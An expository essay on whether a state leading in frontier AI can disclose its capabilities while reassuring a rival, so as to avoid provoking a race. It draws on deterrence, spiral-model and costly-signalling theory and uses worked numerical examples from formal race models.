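# Combining disclosure of AI strength with reassurance to avoid provoking a race

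## Why reveal strength and offer restraint at the same time?

A state that gets well ahead of a rival in a dangerous technology has to decide what to tell that rival. Suppose a laboratory, or the government that oversees it, has an artificial intelligence (AI) system much stronger than the rival's analysts believe. The holder can keep quiet, show the rival what the system does in the hope that the rival will act more cautiously, or show the system and also give the rival some reason to believe that nobody will use it against them. US President Dwight Eisenhower made two early attempts to combine disclosure with reassurance, the Atoms for Peace speech of 1953 and the Open Skies proposal of 1955.

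AI companies already face a version of this choice. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). The company needed to win over investors while also reassuring governments. But an analyst in Beijing could read the same announcement to mean that an American firm now has something close to a weapon.

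Hiding a lead in AI can be risky because it makes it easier for governments to misjudge who is stronger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what a system can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments can therefore disagree considerably about which is stronger, and could go to war with both expecting to win.

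A *disclosure* is a deliberate act that shows a rival a capability it did not know of or had underrated, so a leak or a theft does not count. *Reassurance* means words or acts meant to convince a rival that a capability will not harm its vital interests. A *pairing* is a disclosure and a reassurance planned together and addressed to the same rival. It is meant to avoid a *race*, in which each side speeds up its own programme and accepts more risk because it fears the other's.

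### Two expectations about a show of strength

Political scientists have two well-developed but opposing answers to what happens when a state shows a rival how strong it is. Robert Jervis of Columbia University compared them. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, he explains that deterrence theory attributes wars to states lacking the military strength and credible threats to dissuade a challenger. If that is right, disclosing strength should reduce tensions, because a rival that sees it would lose has no reason to mount a challenge.

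The spiral model predicts a much worse outcome, in which the rival responds to a disclosure of strength with a crash programme. In this model, the disclosure is part of a cycle in which each side arms out of fear, fails to see how threatening its own arming looks to the other, takes the other's response as proof of hostility, and arms again.

A different war supports each model. Threats led to insecurity and then war in 1914, and Jervis notes that a British policy of conciliation also ended in war twenty-five years later. He adds that historians still fiercely dispute the 1914 case, so history doesn't clearly prove either model.

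*The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout for a 2017 course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the mistakes that each model attributes to governments. In the spiral model, a state punishes its rival and expects better behaviour. When the rival behaves worse, the state concludes that the punishment was too mild and adds more. In the deterrence model, the mistake is appeasement. A state makes a concession, and its rival responds with new demands. When the state finally decides to stand firm, the rival no longer believes its warnings and pushes on into a war that neither expected.

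The practical advice conflicts just as sharply. Threats are safer against a state that knows it is the aggressor, because it takes any concession as a sign of weakness. Against a state that only wants to keep what it has, or an aggressor that sincerely believes it is the injured party, threats may do more harm than conciliation. A government planning a disclosure rarely knows which kind of rival it faces, and the rival cannot tell whether the state with the new capability is a *restrained type*, which would not exploit its lead, or an *aggressive type*, which would.

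The spiral model rests on the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the standard definition, which is that much of what a state does to make itself safer leaves other states less safe. People within a country can usually avoid this problem because they can protect themselves without threatening their neighbours, for example by putting bars on their windows. States have fewer such options, since a force large enough to protect a country is often large enough to threaten its neighbours.

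Good intentions do not remove the security dilemma. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, observes that even a state sure of its neighbour's present goodwill must allow for the possibility that the neighbour's intentions will change, and that no state can guarantee its own future conduct. Leaders lose office, and a capability can easily outlast the government that promised not to misuse it.

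The kind of reassurance a rival needs depends on the cause of the conflict. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera complains in *Three Types of Spirals* that researchers have lumped together conflicts with different causes and solutions. Where two governments have simply misread each other, a frank explanation might be enough. But in a spiral that grows from the security dilemma, a state knows that its safety measures threaten others and takes them anyway. A rival that correctly understands that its neighbour could now hurt it has no misunderstanding to clear up, so it will want a change in the capability or in what the neighbour can do with it.

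### The other half of a threat

The case for combining the two messages draws most on *Arms and Influence* (1966), by the American economist Thomas Schelling. In its chapter "The Diplomacy of Violence", Schelling argues that coercion works by giving the victim a choice. The victim has to believe that he will be hurt if he refuses and that he can avoid this by complying. If he expects to be hurt either way, the threat gives him no reason to comply.

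In his next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling writes that "One more step and I shoot" can deter only if the listener also hears "And if you stop I won't." He finds the same structure in ordinary life. Libraries announce amnesties on fines to get their books back, and tax offices do much the same. He also recalls how one of his children remarked that "Daddy's mad already" and so ruined his threat to get angry at another.

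A rival that learns of a powerful new AI system may think it has nothing to gain from restraint. Beijing would be in this position if it concluded that Washington meant to use its lead against China whatever China did. Schelling described the military form of this problem, in which an enemy who believes an attack is coming anyway has more reason to strike, and to strike sooner. Reassurance is therefore part of what makes the disclosure a deterrent.

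Schelling also thought that some assurances are much harder to give than others. The assurance is often implicit when the aim is to stop a rival from doing something new, and it gets stronger with each day that passes quietly. Nobody could misunderstand, for example, what the American garrison in West Berlin was there to resist. But making a rival change course, which Schelling called *compellence*, requires telling the rival how far to go and convincing it that the demands will end there. Someone forced at gunpoint to retreat a mile wants to know that he won't then be told to retreat another.

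Unlike the garrison, an AI system does not mark a boundary. A government that reveals one may want its rival not to steal it, not to attack the data centres that run it, or to slow down its own research. The first two are deterrent demands, which the rival can meet by doing nothing. A demand to slow down is compellence, and the rival will ask what further demands will follow. If the government doesn't state its demand, the rival has to guess, and a frightened rival will probably guess badly.

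In theory, strength and reassurance fit together. Jervis notes that many of the same people developed both deterrence theory and arms control, and that both fields need threats and promises that depend on what the other side does. He also warns that the two sets of advice often contradict each other in practice. In the case of AI disclosure, a generous promise may persuade an aggressive rival that the discloser lacks the nerve to use its capabilities, while an impressive demonstration may make the promise harder to believe.

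Some rivals will not respond to any combination of strength and restraint. Jervis cites Maxim Litvinov, the former Soviet foreign minister, who privately told an American correspondent in 1946 that the Soviet Union would answer Western concessions with further demands. A rival with purely defensive aims may be just as hard to reassure, because it may suspect that a friendly gesture is a trick to make it lower its guard. Or the two sides may be in what Jervis calls a "deep" security dilemma, where both would give up expansion in return for safety, but shifting power, technology or their own high standards of security make safety unattainable. The combination is most likely to work with a rival that is more afraid than ambitious and whose fear the discloser can reduce.

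### What the rival is afraid of

"Fear" covers several different things here, and a promise that settles one of them may leave another untouched.

One reason is the fear of falling behind. Jervis recounts that when American officials argued over whether to rush development of the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that a Soviet bomb arriving first would make catastrophe almost certain. The prospect of coming second was alarming even without evidence that Moscow planned to attack, and a pledge of peaceful intent would have done little to ease that fear.

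A state that fears coercion fears what a stronger rival could demand. Before the First World War, Britain saw its navy as protection for its shipping and Germany's new fleet as a weapon aimed at Britain. The Germans saw that in any quarrel Britain could seize German colonies and cut off German trade. Jervis concludes that the British navy was an important instrument of coercion, whether or not Britain intended it to be. An AI system able to break into power grids and banks could have the same effect without being used, because both sides would know about it when they negotiated.

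A rival may also fear being attacked before it can catch up. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could locate a country's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence, leaving that country unable to retaliate. That would come close to a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on rivals and keep that position. Others doubt this. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligent system devised them. But they point out that even a groundless fear of a first strike can make a government quick to use force in a crisis.

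Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a frightened state would start a preventive war over AI. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, an attack might not destroy the other's programme, and politicians without concrete evidence of superintelligence tend to dismiss it as science fiction. A convincing disclosure would weaken the third reason by supplying that evidence. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be most likely to risk nuclear war if it could see a rival's AI improving itself at runaway speed. A more persuasive disclosure therefore needs stronger reassurance.

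How strongly a rival reacts also depends on its *exposure*, meaning how much it stands to lose if the holder exploits the capability. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does, but one that a single blow could ruin has to act on the first ambiguous sign. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the Channel and could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, felt it had to police its neighbours' politics. The two camps in the hydrogen bomb debate disagreed about how much a Soviet lead could hurt.

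### Where the United States and China stand

In December 2026 the United States is ahead in *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whether released or kept internal. American companies make the strongest publicly available models, the best Chinese models are some months behind, and the United States has far more computing power for AI. The real gap is probably wider than the visible one, because leading American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff use heavily and that it had no plans to offer to outsiders, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The two governments have begun to talk, and in September they agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence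 dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Rendall and colleagues judged in October that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but a badly handled disclosure could change that.

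## When does a show of strength start a race?

A rival that learns of a powerful new AI system has to decide whether to speed up its own programme. Its choice depends on how likely it thinks the other state is to exploit the lead, how much it would lose if that happened, and how serious the downsides of racing are. A small model with illustrative numbers makes the decision easier to follow.

### The rival's sums

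Suppose the rival is not yet racing and cannot tell whether it faces a restrained state or an aggressive one. If it holds back and the other state is restrained, it loses nothing. If it holds back and the other state is aggressive, it loses an amount equal to its exposure. Racing costs the same in either case: money, scientists who could have done other work, and a greater risk of accidents. To keep things simple, assume that racing removes the exposure altogether. The rival then races if

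*probability that the other state is aggressive × exposure > cost of racing*

Suppose the rival puts the probability of aggression at 40%, its exposure is 20, and it would lose 15 by racing. Holding back has an expected loss of 0.4 × 20 = 8, which is less than 15, so the rival holds back. If the other state then discloses a system that raises the rival's exposure to 60, the expected loss from holding back rises to 24, and the rival races. It still puts the probability of aggression at 40%, but it has correctly learned that it has more to lose.

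The discloser can fix this by lowering the rival's belief in aggression below 25% (15 ÷ 60), by cutting the rival's exposure below 37.5 (15 ÷ 0.4), or by combining smaller reductions in both. Lowering the belief to 30% or cutting the exposure to 45 would not be enough alone, since either would leave an expected loss of 18. Doing both would reduce the loss to 13.5, which is below 15.

| Situation | Belief in aggression | Exposure | Expected loss | Choice if racing costs 15 |
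|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disclosure | 40% | 20 | 8 | Holds back |
| Disclosure alone | 40% | 60 | 24 | Races |
| Disclosure, with more trust | 20% | 60 | 12 | Holds back |
| Disclosure, with less exposure | 40% | 35 | 14 | Holds back |
| Disclosure, with some of each | 30% | 45 | 13.5 | Holds back |

A reassuring signal lowers the rival's estimate of the chance of aggression only if some aggressive states don't send it. Imagine 100 states in the discloser's position, 60 restrained and 40 aggressive, and suppose that every restrained state sends the signal. If half the aggressive states copy it, 80 states send it, 20 of them aggressive. A rival that sees the signal then puts the chance of aggression at 25%, the highest level at which it doesn't prefer to race. If more than half copy it, the rival races. *Mimicry*, where an aggressive state sends the same signal to win trust, must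 therefore be fairly uncommon for the signal to prevent a race. This usually means that sending the signal must set an aggressive state back more than a restrained one.

If all restrained states send the signal, the rival can also infer that a state that sends nothing is aggressive, and would race against it even at the old exposure of 20.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) derives a condition of the same form. In its model, a rival that doesn't hold back starts a preventive war, though the paper notes that fear could also push foreign governments into reckless AI development. The rival holds back only if the chance that a restrained United States later turns aggressive is no greater than the cost of fighting divided by what the rival would lose. With the numbers used here, even a state that everybody trusts today would set off a race if the rival saw more than a 25% chance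 of that state later turning aggressive.

They add that modest reassurance might be enough while the rival still doubts that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is close to having one, or that Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival. In the worked example, the rival's exposure might have been 20 because it saw a one-in-three chance of losing 60. A convincing demonstration makes the rival certain of the capability and raises its exposure to 60.

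Analysts disagree about how large the exposure could be. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware roughly tenfold. The leading country might then build enough, quickly enough, to make a disarming nuclear strike realistic. Rendall and colleagues, however, cite analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. A rival that expects to catch up anyway needs reassurance only until it does.

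### Which secrets governments choose to reveal

The discussion so far has taken disclosure as given, but governments choose what to disclose with their own advantage in mind. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, described the policy in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." The political scientists Green and Long (2017) quote him in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, a study of *clandestine capabilities*, which may stop working once an opponent knows about them. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. When a spy ring told Moscow, the United States lost much of this ability and needed years to recover even part of it.

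Green and Long advise officials to consider, before revealing a capability, how hard it would be to replace and how well the adversary could respond. They give the example of CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command, which is known from East German intelligence sources. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so secrecy made sense. In 1983, however, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, to prove that Moscow was lying about the Korean airliner it had shot down. This disclosure was less risky because the United States had other ways of listening and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul.

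In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long reach the same two conditions: states reveal more when they could duplicate the capability and when the adversary may not be able to counter it. Most earlier scholars thought that states have little reason to reveal such secrets. Green and Long argue that in long peacetime rivalries the political gains from revealing them can outweigh the military loss, and they support this with an extended history of Cold War submarine hunting.

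Green and Long consider the discloser's decision, and they expect the rival to respond with a countermeasure rather than a race. In the worked example, a rival that could repair its weakness at a loss of 5 would do that rather than lose 15 by racing or accept an expected loss of 24. Revealing a secret that the rival can easily neutralise is therefore unlikely to start a race, but governments prefer to keep such secrets. They are more willing to reveal what the rival cannot counter, and then racing may be its only protection.

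Frontier AI may fall mostly into this more alarming group. A rival can fix a software flaw once it knows about it, but an AI system that can find such flaws could still find others.

A government can also try to reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. According to Green and Long, the United States apparently managed this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s by letting the Soviets see that stealth worked while feeding them false technical information. In 1988 the Central Intelligence Agency still had no evidence of a Soviet system for defeating stealth. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, also recommends showing a weapon's effects while hiding its technical details. He adds that peacetime impressions can be badly wrong. Soviet warships looked formidable with their missiles and guns on deck, while better American ships kept their missiles out of sight below.

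Hiding how an AI system works, or giving false information about it, works less well when the discloser also wants to reassure a rival. A rival that cannot see how the system works has trouble judging its limits and may assume the worst. If the rival discovers that some of what it learned was false, it has good reason to doubt any promise the discloser made along with it.

Some governments want the rival to react. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* says one purpose of disclosure is to provoke competitors into spending money on defences against a threat they only partly understand. That might be clever in a competition over conventional weapons, but it is a much worse idea if the rival's hurried AI programme could cause an accident that harms both countries.

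Disclosures also happen in crises. Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* identifies three situations in which a state might reveal a secret capability during one: as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. A rival in a crisis probably already thinks aggression is likely. In the worked example, if the rival puts the chance at 60%, an exposure of just over 25 is enough to make it race.

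### Learning who is ahead

The best-known formal model of an AI race seems to favour secrecy. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that several teams are already racing and models how careful they will be. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, always builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The more *enmity* a team feels towards the others, the more it minds losing. At full enmity, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

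When all teams know each other's skill, safety depends on how far the leader is ahead of the runner-up. At full enmity, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader ahead by 0.3 takes a 70% risk of disaster. If the lead is large enough, the runner-up has too little to gain from skimping on safety, so the leader can be careful.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for two teams can be used to calculate how information affects the chance of disaster. With full enmity, and skill varying over a range twice as wide as the most a team can gain by giving up safety, the chance is zero if neither team knows even its own skill, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both teams know both skills. With half the enmity and half that range, the chance is lower when both teams know both skills (42%) than when each knows only its own (56%). Complete ignorance is still safest,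 though Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can hinder trust and agreements. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly cites an earlier result that a moratorium on superintelligence is stable in more cases when states are less certain who is ahead.

A large revealed lead makes competition pointless in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but in the worked example it increases the rival's exposure and gives it more reason to race. The results differ because the example assumes that racing always removes the exposure. If racing only has some chance of removing it, then with an expected loss of 24, a race that costs 15 is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 62.5%. If the disclosure persuades the rival that its chance is 50%, the expected benefit of racing falls to 12 and the rival holds back.

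A lead may therefore be most dangerous to reveal when it is big enough to frighten the rival but still seems possible to close. Beijing could see the current American lead in AI that way, although China's shortage of computing power makes it harder to catch up.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. They introduce *decisiveness*, written *m*, which measures how reliably a better performance turns into victory. If *k* is a state's performance, meaning its capability minus its safety, the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

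*e^(m·k₁) ÷ (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))*

A side with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1 and 88% when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100%, which is what Armstrong and colleagues assume.

This changes the case for secrecy considerably. When luck plays a large part, even a state that knows its rival is close behind gains little by cutting corners. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in that case, because it stops states from wrongly believing that they are behind and taking desperate risks. In the main numerical example, where enmity is close to its maximum, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* rises above about 6, at which point a lead of 0.2 wins roughly 77% of the time. In *Information in risky technology races*, a shorter account, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that leading AI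 laboratories had published their results and still invested in safety, contrary to what the work of Armstrong and colleagues suggests. They also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

Decisiveness can change as research advances. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and they spent heavily on it. If AI follows the same course, disclosing strength could become dangerous as the research nears its goal, even if it would have been harmless earlier.

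Both models leave out the choice that matters most here, whether to enter a race, because they assume the states are already racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues also treat budgets and the spread of information as fixed. The models can show how a disclosure affects the danger of a race, but not whether it would start one. The worked example covers the decision to enter, but not how carefully the rival would then proceed. The rival's caution matters to the discloser as well. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's choices contribute to a disaster, overall risk rises, partly because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

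Their historical cases bear more directly on whether a rival enters a race. Before October 1957, Washington knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority. The launch of Sputnik changed his mind, and the United States put up its own satellite four months later. The race began after a rival that was not far ahead revealed a capability that the United States had underestimated.

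South Africa, by contrast, assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had five more by 1990, and no rival raced to match it. Emery-Xu and colleagues class this as a race between states close in capability, but they also say that South Africa's rivals did not know how far behind they were. The case is therefore better evidence that a state won't race against a lead it doesn't know about than that secrecy discourages racing between states close in capability.

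### When disclosure calms a rival

A disclosure can reveal limits as well as strengths. A rival that has heard alarming rumours may learn that a system is very good at breaking into computers but cannot do what the rival feared most. If the rival believed its exposure was 60 and learns that it is 20, its expected loss falls from 24 to 8. Albert Einstein, whom Emery-Xu and colleagues quote, later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

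During the missile race of the late 1950s, the truth might have calmed American fears. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping that the Americans would give up the contest. Instead, the US Air Force estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. Better information in 1961 showed that the Americans had 40 of these missiles and the Soviets had 4.

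Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet openness might have prevented this race. Their own figures make that less certain, because the American force grew from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 in the four years after Washington learned that the Soviet Union was weak. Correcting a fear may do little once a large programme is under way. Moscow also had an obvious reason not to be open, since openness would have revealed its weakness.

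Disclosure may also convince a rival that it cannot win. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries such as Argentina and Brazil stayed out of a race they were losing, though they were capable of building nuclear weapons. But these countries also got access to peaceful nuclear technology and faced retaliation if they built a bomb, so hopelessness was only part of the reason. North Korea was also far behind and built nuclear weapons anyway. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of risky technology races between states, finds a similar limit, with the laggard waiting until it catches up to use the technology if it is not very capable or the two sides are only moderately hostile.

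Evidence that the technology is dangerous could calm a rival by raising the loss it expects from racing. If a disclosure included convincing proof that the new system was hard to control, the rival might put that loss at 25 instead of 15 and hold back, even though it expected to lose 24 by doing so. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a contest in which two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. If capabilities run ahead of safety, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, they race. When it is high enough, and the firms base their strategies on the current state of play, the only stable outcome is for the leader to slow down and let safety catch up. At risk levels in between, either outcome is possible. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might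 also apply to competition between the United States and China. A rival would need to check such evidence for itself, though, because a leading state has an interest in exaggerating the dangers of catching up.

Secrecy does harm in this model, unlike in the one by Armstrong and colleagues. Each firm can risk slowing down because it would see the other speeding up and respond. If firms can hide their internal systems until they deploy them, a firm that cheats has time to build a larger lead, and restraint becomes harder to sustain. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose a safety level only once, so they can't respond to new information about a rival's restraint by showing more restraint themselves. A single disclosure puts the rival in a position closer to that of those teams, because it learns how strong the other side was on one day but still cannot see what happens next.

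Even continuous observation has drawbacks when trust is limited. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model, assumes that each firm suspects the other would never stop. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or race to disaster, and faster detection can at first make stopping less likely, because each firm prefers to wait until it sees the other stop. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection is faster still. This suspicion differs from a fear of aggression, since a state might refuse to slow down even if it would never use its lead against anyone. A rival with this worry needs evidence that the other side would stop, which a promise of peaceful use does not provide.

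## What makes a promise of restraint believable?

A state that plans to dominate its rival can promise not to and lose nothing by it. Political scientists call such statements *cheap talk*. A rival can learn a little from them, for instance by watching whether officials keep to the same position for years, but a government that fears for its survival will look for a *costly signal*, an act that conveys intent because a state with other intentions would lose too much by copying it.

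Most theory on costly signals concerns threats. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compares two ways for leaders to show that they mean what they say. They can *tie their hands*, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning, or *sink costs* by spending money immediately, for example on mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, because a leader who carries out the threat avoids the punishment, but this also makes war more likely.

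Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more kinds of cost, based on when the state pays and whether its later actions change the cost. Suppose the United States builds a nuclear base in a foreign country to show that it would defend that country. The construction is a sunk cost. The upkeep, which Quek puts at roughly $260 million a year for a base in Europe, is an *installment cost*, which the state pays later whatever happens. Bomb shelters are a *reducible cost*, which the government pays at once but partly recovers if it goes to war, because fewer of its people die.

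CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied the same four kinds to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Military example | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, a state that keeps its word pays nothing | A public threat that voters would punish a leader for dropping | A public commitment to test AI models |
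| Sunk costs | At once | No | Building a nuclear base abroad | Building facilities to test AI |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Running the base | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, a state that follows through recovers some of the cost | Building bomb shelters | Investing in AI models that people can interpret more easily |

Real signals are usually of several kinds at once. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's naval blockade cost money to start and more to maintain, and it staked his reputation on the outcome. He also evacuated military families from the American base at Guantanamo, which would have reduced the harm to Americans in a war.

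The AI examples also show why an expensive signal can be weak evidence of restraint. A government that wants to dominate its rivals needs well-tested AI that its staff can interpret, perhaps more than a peaceful government does. Patell and Guest make the same point about research into getting AI models to follow written rules. Developers and governments want models to follow rules anyway, so a rival learns little when they fund this research.

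### Spending money and accepting limits

Suppose avoiding a race is worth 10 to a restrained state and 30 to an aggressive one. The aggressive state values it more because, if its rival holds back, it can build up its lead and then use that lead.

If the state spends 8 solely to show good faith, the rival learns nothing, because restrained and aggressive states would both spend that much. Raising the amount to 12 makes matters worse, because only an aggressive state would still spend it, so the rival should treat the spending as a warning.

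Now suppose the state can accept a limit on what it does with its AI. The limit lowers a restrained state's payoff by 5 and an aggressive state's by 35, because it mostly removes uses that only an aggressive state wants. The restrained state accepts the limit and the aggressive one refuses.

| Signal | Restrained state | Aggressive state | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn 8 | 10 − 8 = 2, so it pays | 30 − 8 = 22, so it pays | Nothing |
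| Burn 12 | 10 − 12 = −2, so it refuses | 30 − 12 = 18, so it pays | A state that pays is aggressive |
| Accept the limit | 10 − 5 = 5, so it accepts | 30 − 35 = −5, so it refuses | A state that accepts is restrained |

The limit works only if it will last. If an aggressive state thinks it has more than a one-in-seven chance of later escaping the limit without penalty, the limit's expected cost falls below 30 and the state accepts after all.

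Honest states can also refuse a limit. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that military restraint usually leaves a state more exposed, to the rival it wants to reassure or to somebody else. If a limit on American AI also weakened the United States against Russia, a restrained American government's loss from accepting it might rise from 5 to 12. That government would refuse the limit, so Beijing could no longer treat a refusal as proof of aggression.

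States that want to look tough have an easier time, because they can buy weapons they would need anyway in a fight. Yoder concludes that reassurance is systematically harder than showing resolve, though still possible under some conditions.

A rival may also struggle to tell which issue a friendly or unfriendly act is about. China's push for control of the South China Sea might be about natural resources and national identity, which matter little to Washington, or about military power and shipping routes, which matter a great deal. An aggressive state has good reason to hide which it is. Yoder notes that Nazi Germany presented its expansion in the 1930s as an effort to reunite ethnic Germans. With AI, a government could accept strict limits on a use that barely worries its rival and keep the use that its rival fears.

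### Starting with smaller risks

The most hopeful theory of reassurance comes from the political scientist Andrew Kydd. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) shows that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Kydd applied the theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at the end of the Cold War, and developed it further in a 2005 book.

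*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out Kydd's game with simple numbers. Two states meet twice. Each time, they decide simultaneously whether to cooperate or *defect*, and neither knows whether the other is restrained or aggressive. The payoffs at the second meeting are as follows.

| Outcome for a state | If it is restrained | If it is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
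| It defects while the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates while the other defects | −1 | −1 |

The payoffs at the first meeting have the same pattern but can be smaller. Kydd defines trust as the probability a state assigns to the other side being restrained.

Suppose trust is 20%. A restrained state would defect in a single meeting at full stakes, because cooperating makes sense only if trust is at least 50%. Now add an earlier meeting at half the stakes. If restrained states cooperate at this first meeting and aggressive ones defect, each side will know the other's type before the second. A restrained state can expect a total of 0.2 if it starts by cooperating and 0.1 if it starts by defecting. These figures are reversed for an aggressive state, so it defects at the first meeting and reveals its type. Two restrained states recognise each other and then cooperate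 at full stakes.

Restraint in the first meeting is believable only if the stakes are high enough that an aggressive state wouldn't fake it, but low enough that a restrained state would risk it. If the stakes are only a fifth of their full size, an aggressive state does better by cooperating first and striking later (0.28) than by striking immediately (0.08). At full stakes, a restrained state won't risk cooperating. With these payoffs and 20% trust, the stakes of the first meeting must be between 40% and 67% of the full stakes. At 10% trust, the range is only 20% to 25%.

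A suitable range exists however low the trust is. This is Kydd's answer to *offensive realists*, who hold that states can never be sure enough of each other's intentions and must assume the worst. His logic is sound, but a government that slightly misjudged its rival's trust could easily miss a range as narrow as 20% to 25%. When Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory, low trust did more damage than Kydd's theory predicts.

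The mechanism depends on temptation. Both types lose the same amount if the other side exploits them, but only the aggressive type gives up something it wants by cooperating. In Kydd's game, the temptation in the first meeting is large enough to reveal this difference.

### When the temptation comes later

Patell and Guest's game removes the early temptation. Its moves come in this order:

1. Chance makes the United States restrained or aggressive, and only the United States knows which.
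2. The United States chooses how costly a signal to send.
3. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war.
4. If there is no war, the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

Suppose war would leave each side 10 worse off, and domination is worth 20 to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained state then gains 10 by avoiding the war, while an aggressive state gains 30 because it also gets to dominate. These are the same values as in the earlier example, with a war in place of a race.

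Sunk costs cannot show whether a state is restrained or aggressive here. A restrained state will accept a cost of up to 10 to prevent the war, but an aggressive state will accept up to 30, so it can copy anything the restrained state is willing to do. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the state bears them whether or not it exploits its advantage.

Tying hands can work, but only by restraining both types. If the penalty for exploiting the advantage is at least 20, even an aggressive state gains nothing from domination. Both types then make the promise and keep it, so the rival is safe but learns nothing about American intentions. If the penalty is 15, an aggressive state makes the promise, waits, then breaks it for a net gain of 5.

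A larger penalty still won't make the aggressive state reveal itself, because if it makes the promise and keeps it, it ends with 0, which is better than losing 10 in a war. Patell and Guest find an exception when an aggressive state fears losing an unused advantage so much that it would rather fight at once. With these numbers, the exception requires a penalty of at least 30 and a state that sees leaving the advantage unused as at least as bad as the war.

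With a reducible cost, the United States would hand over something valuable in advance and get it back only if it stayed restrained. Patell and Guest consider this one of the more promising kinds of signal because it doesn't rely on anyone's disapproval. But the same threshold applies, so the deposit would need to be worth at least as much as domination.

The limit in the earlier example must therefore take away more than future domination. An aggressive state would lose 20 by giving up future domination, and it would accept that to avoid losing 10 in a war, since refusing would leave it with neither peace nor domination. A limit that takes 35 from it must also rule out things it could enjoy without a decisive advantage, such as using AI to put pressure on smaller neighbours. A limit on future domination alone can protect the rival, but it won't show the rival which type of state it faces.

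A signal that an aggressive actor would be unlikely to send makes the rival think aggression is less likely, while a binding limit reduces the harm the rival could suffer. Either may be enough to prevent a race.

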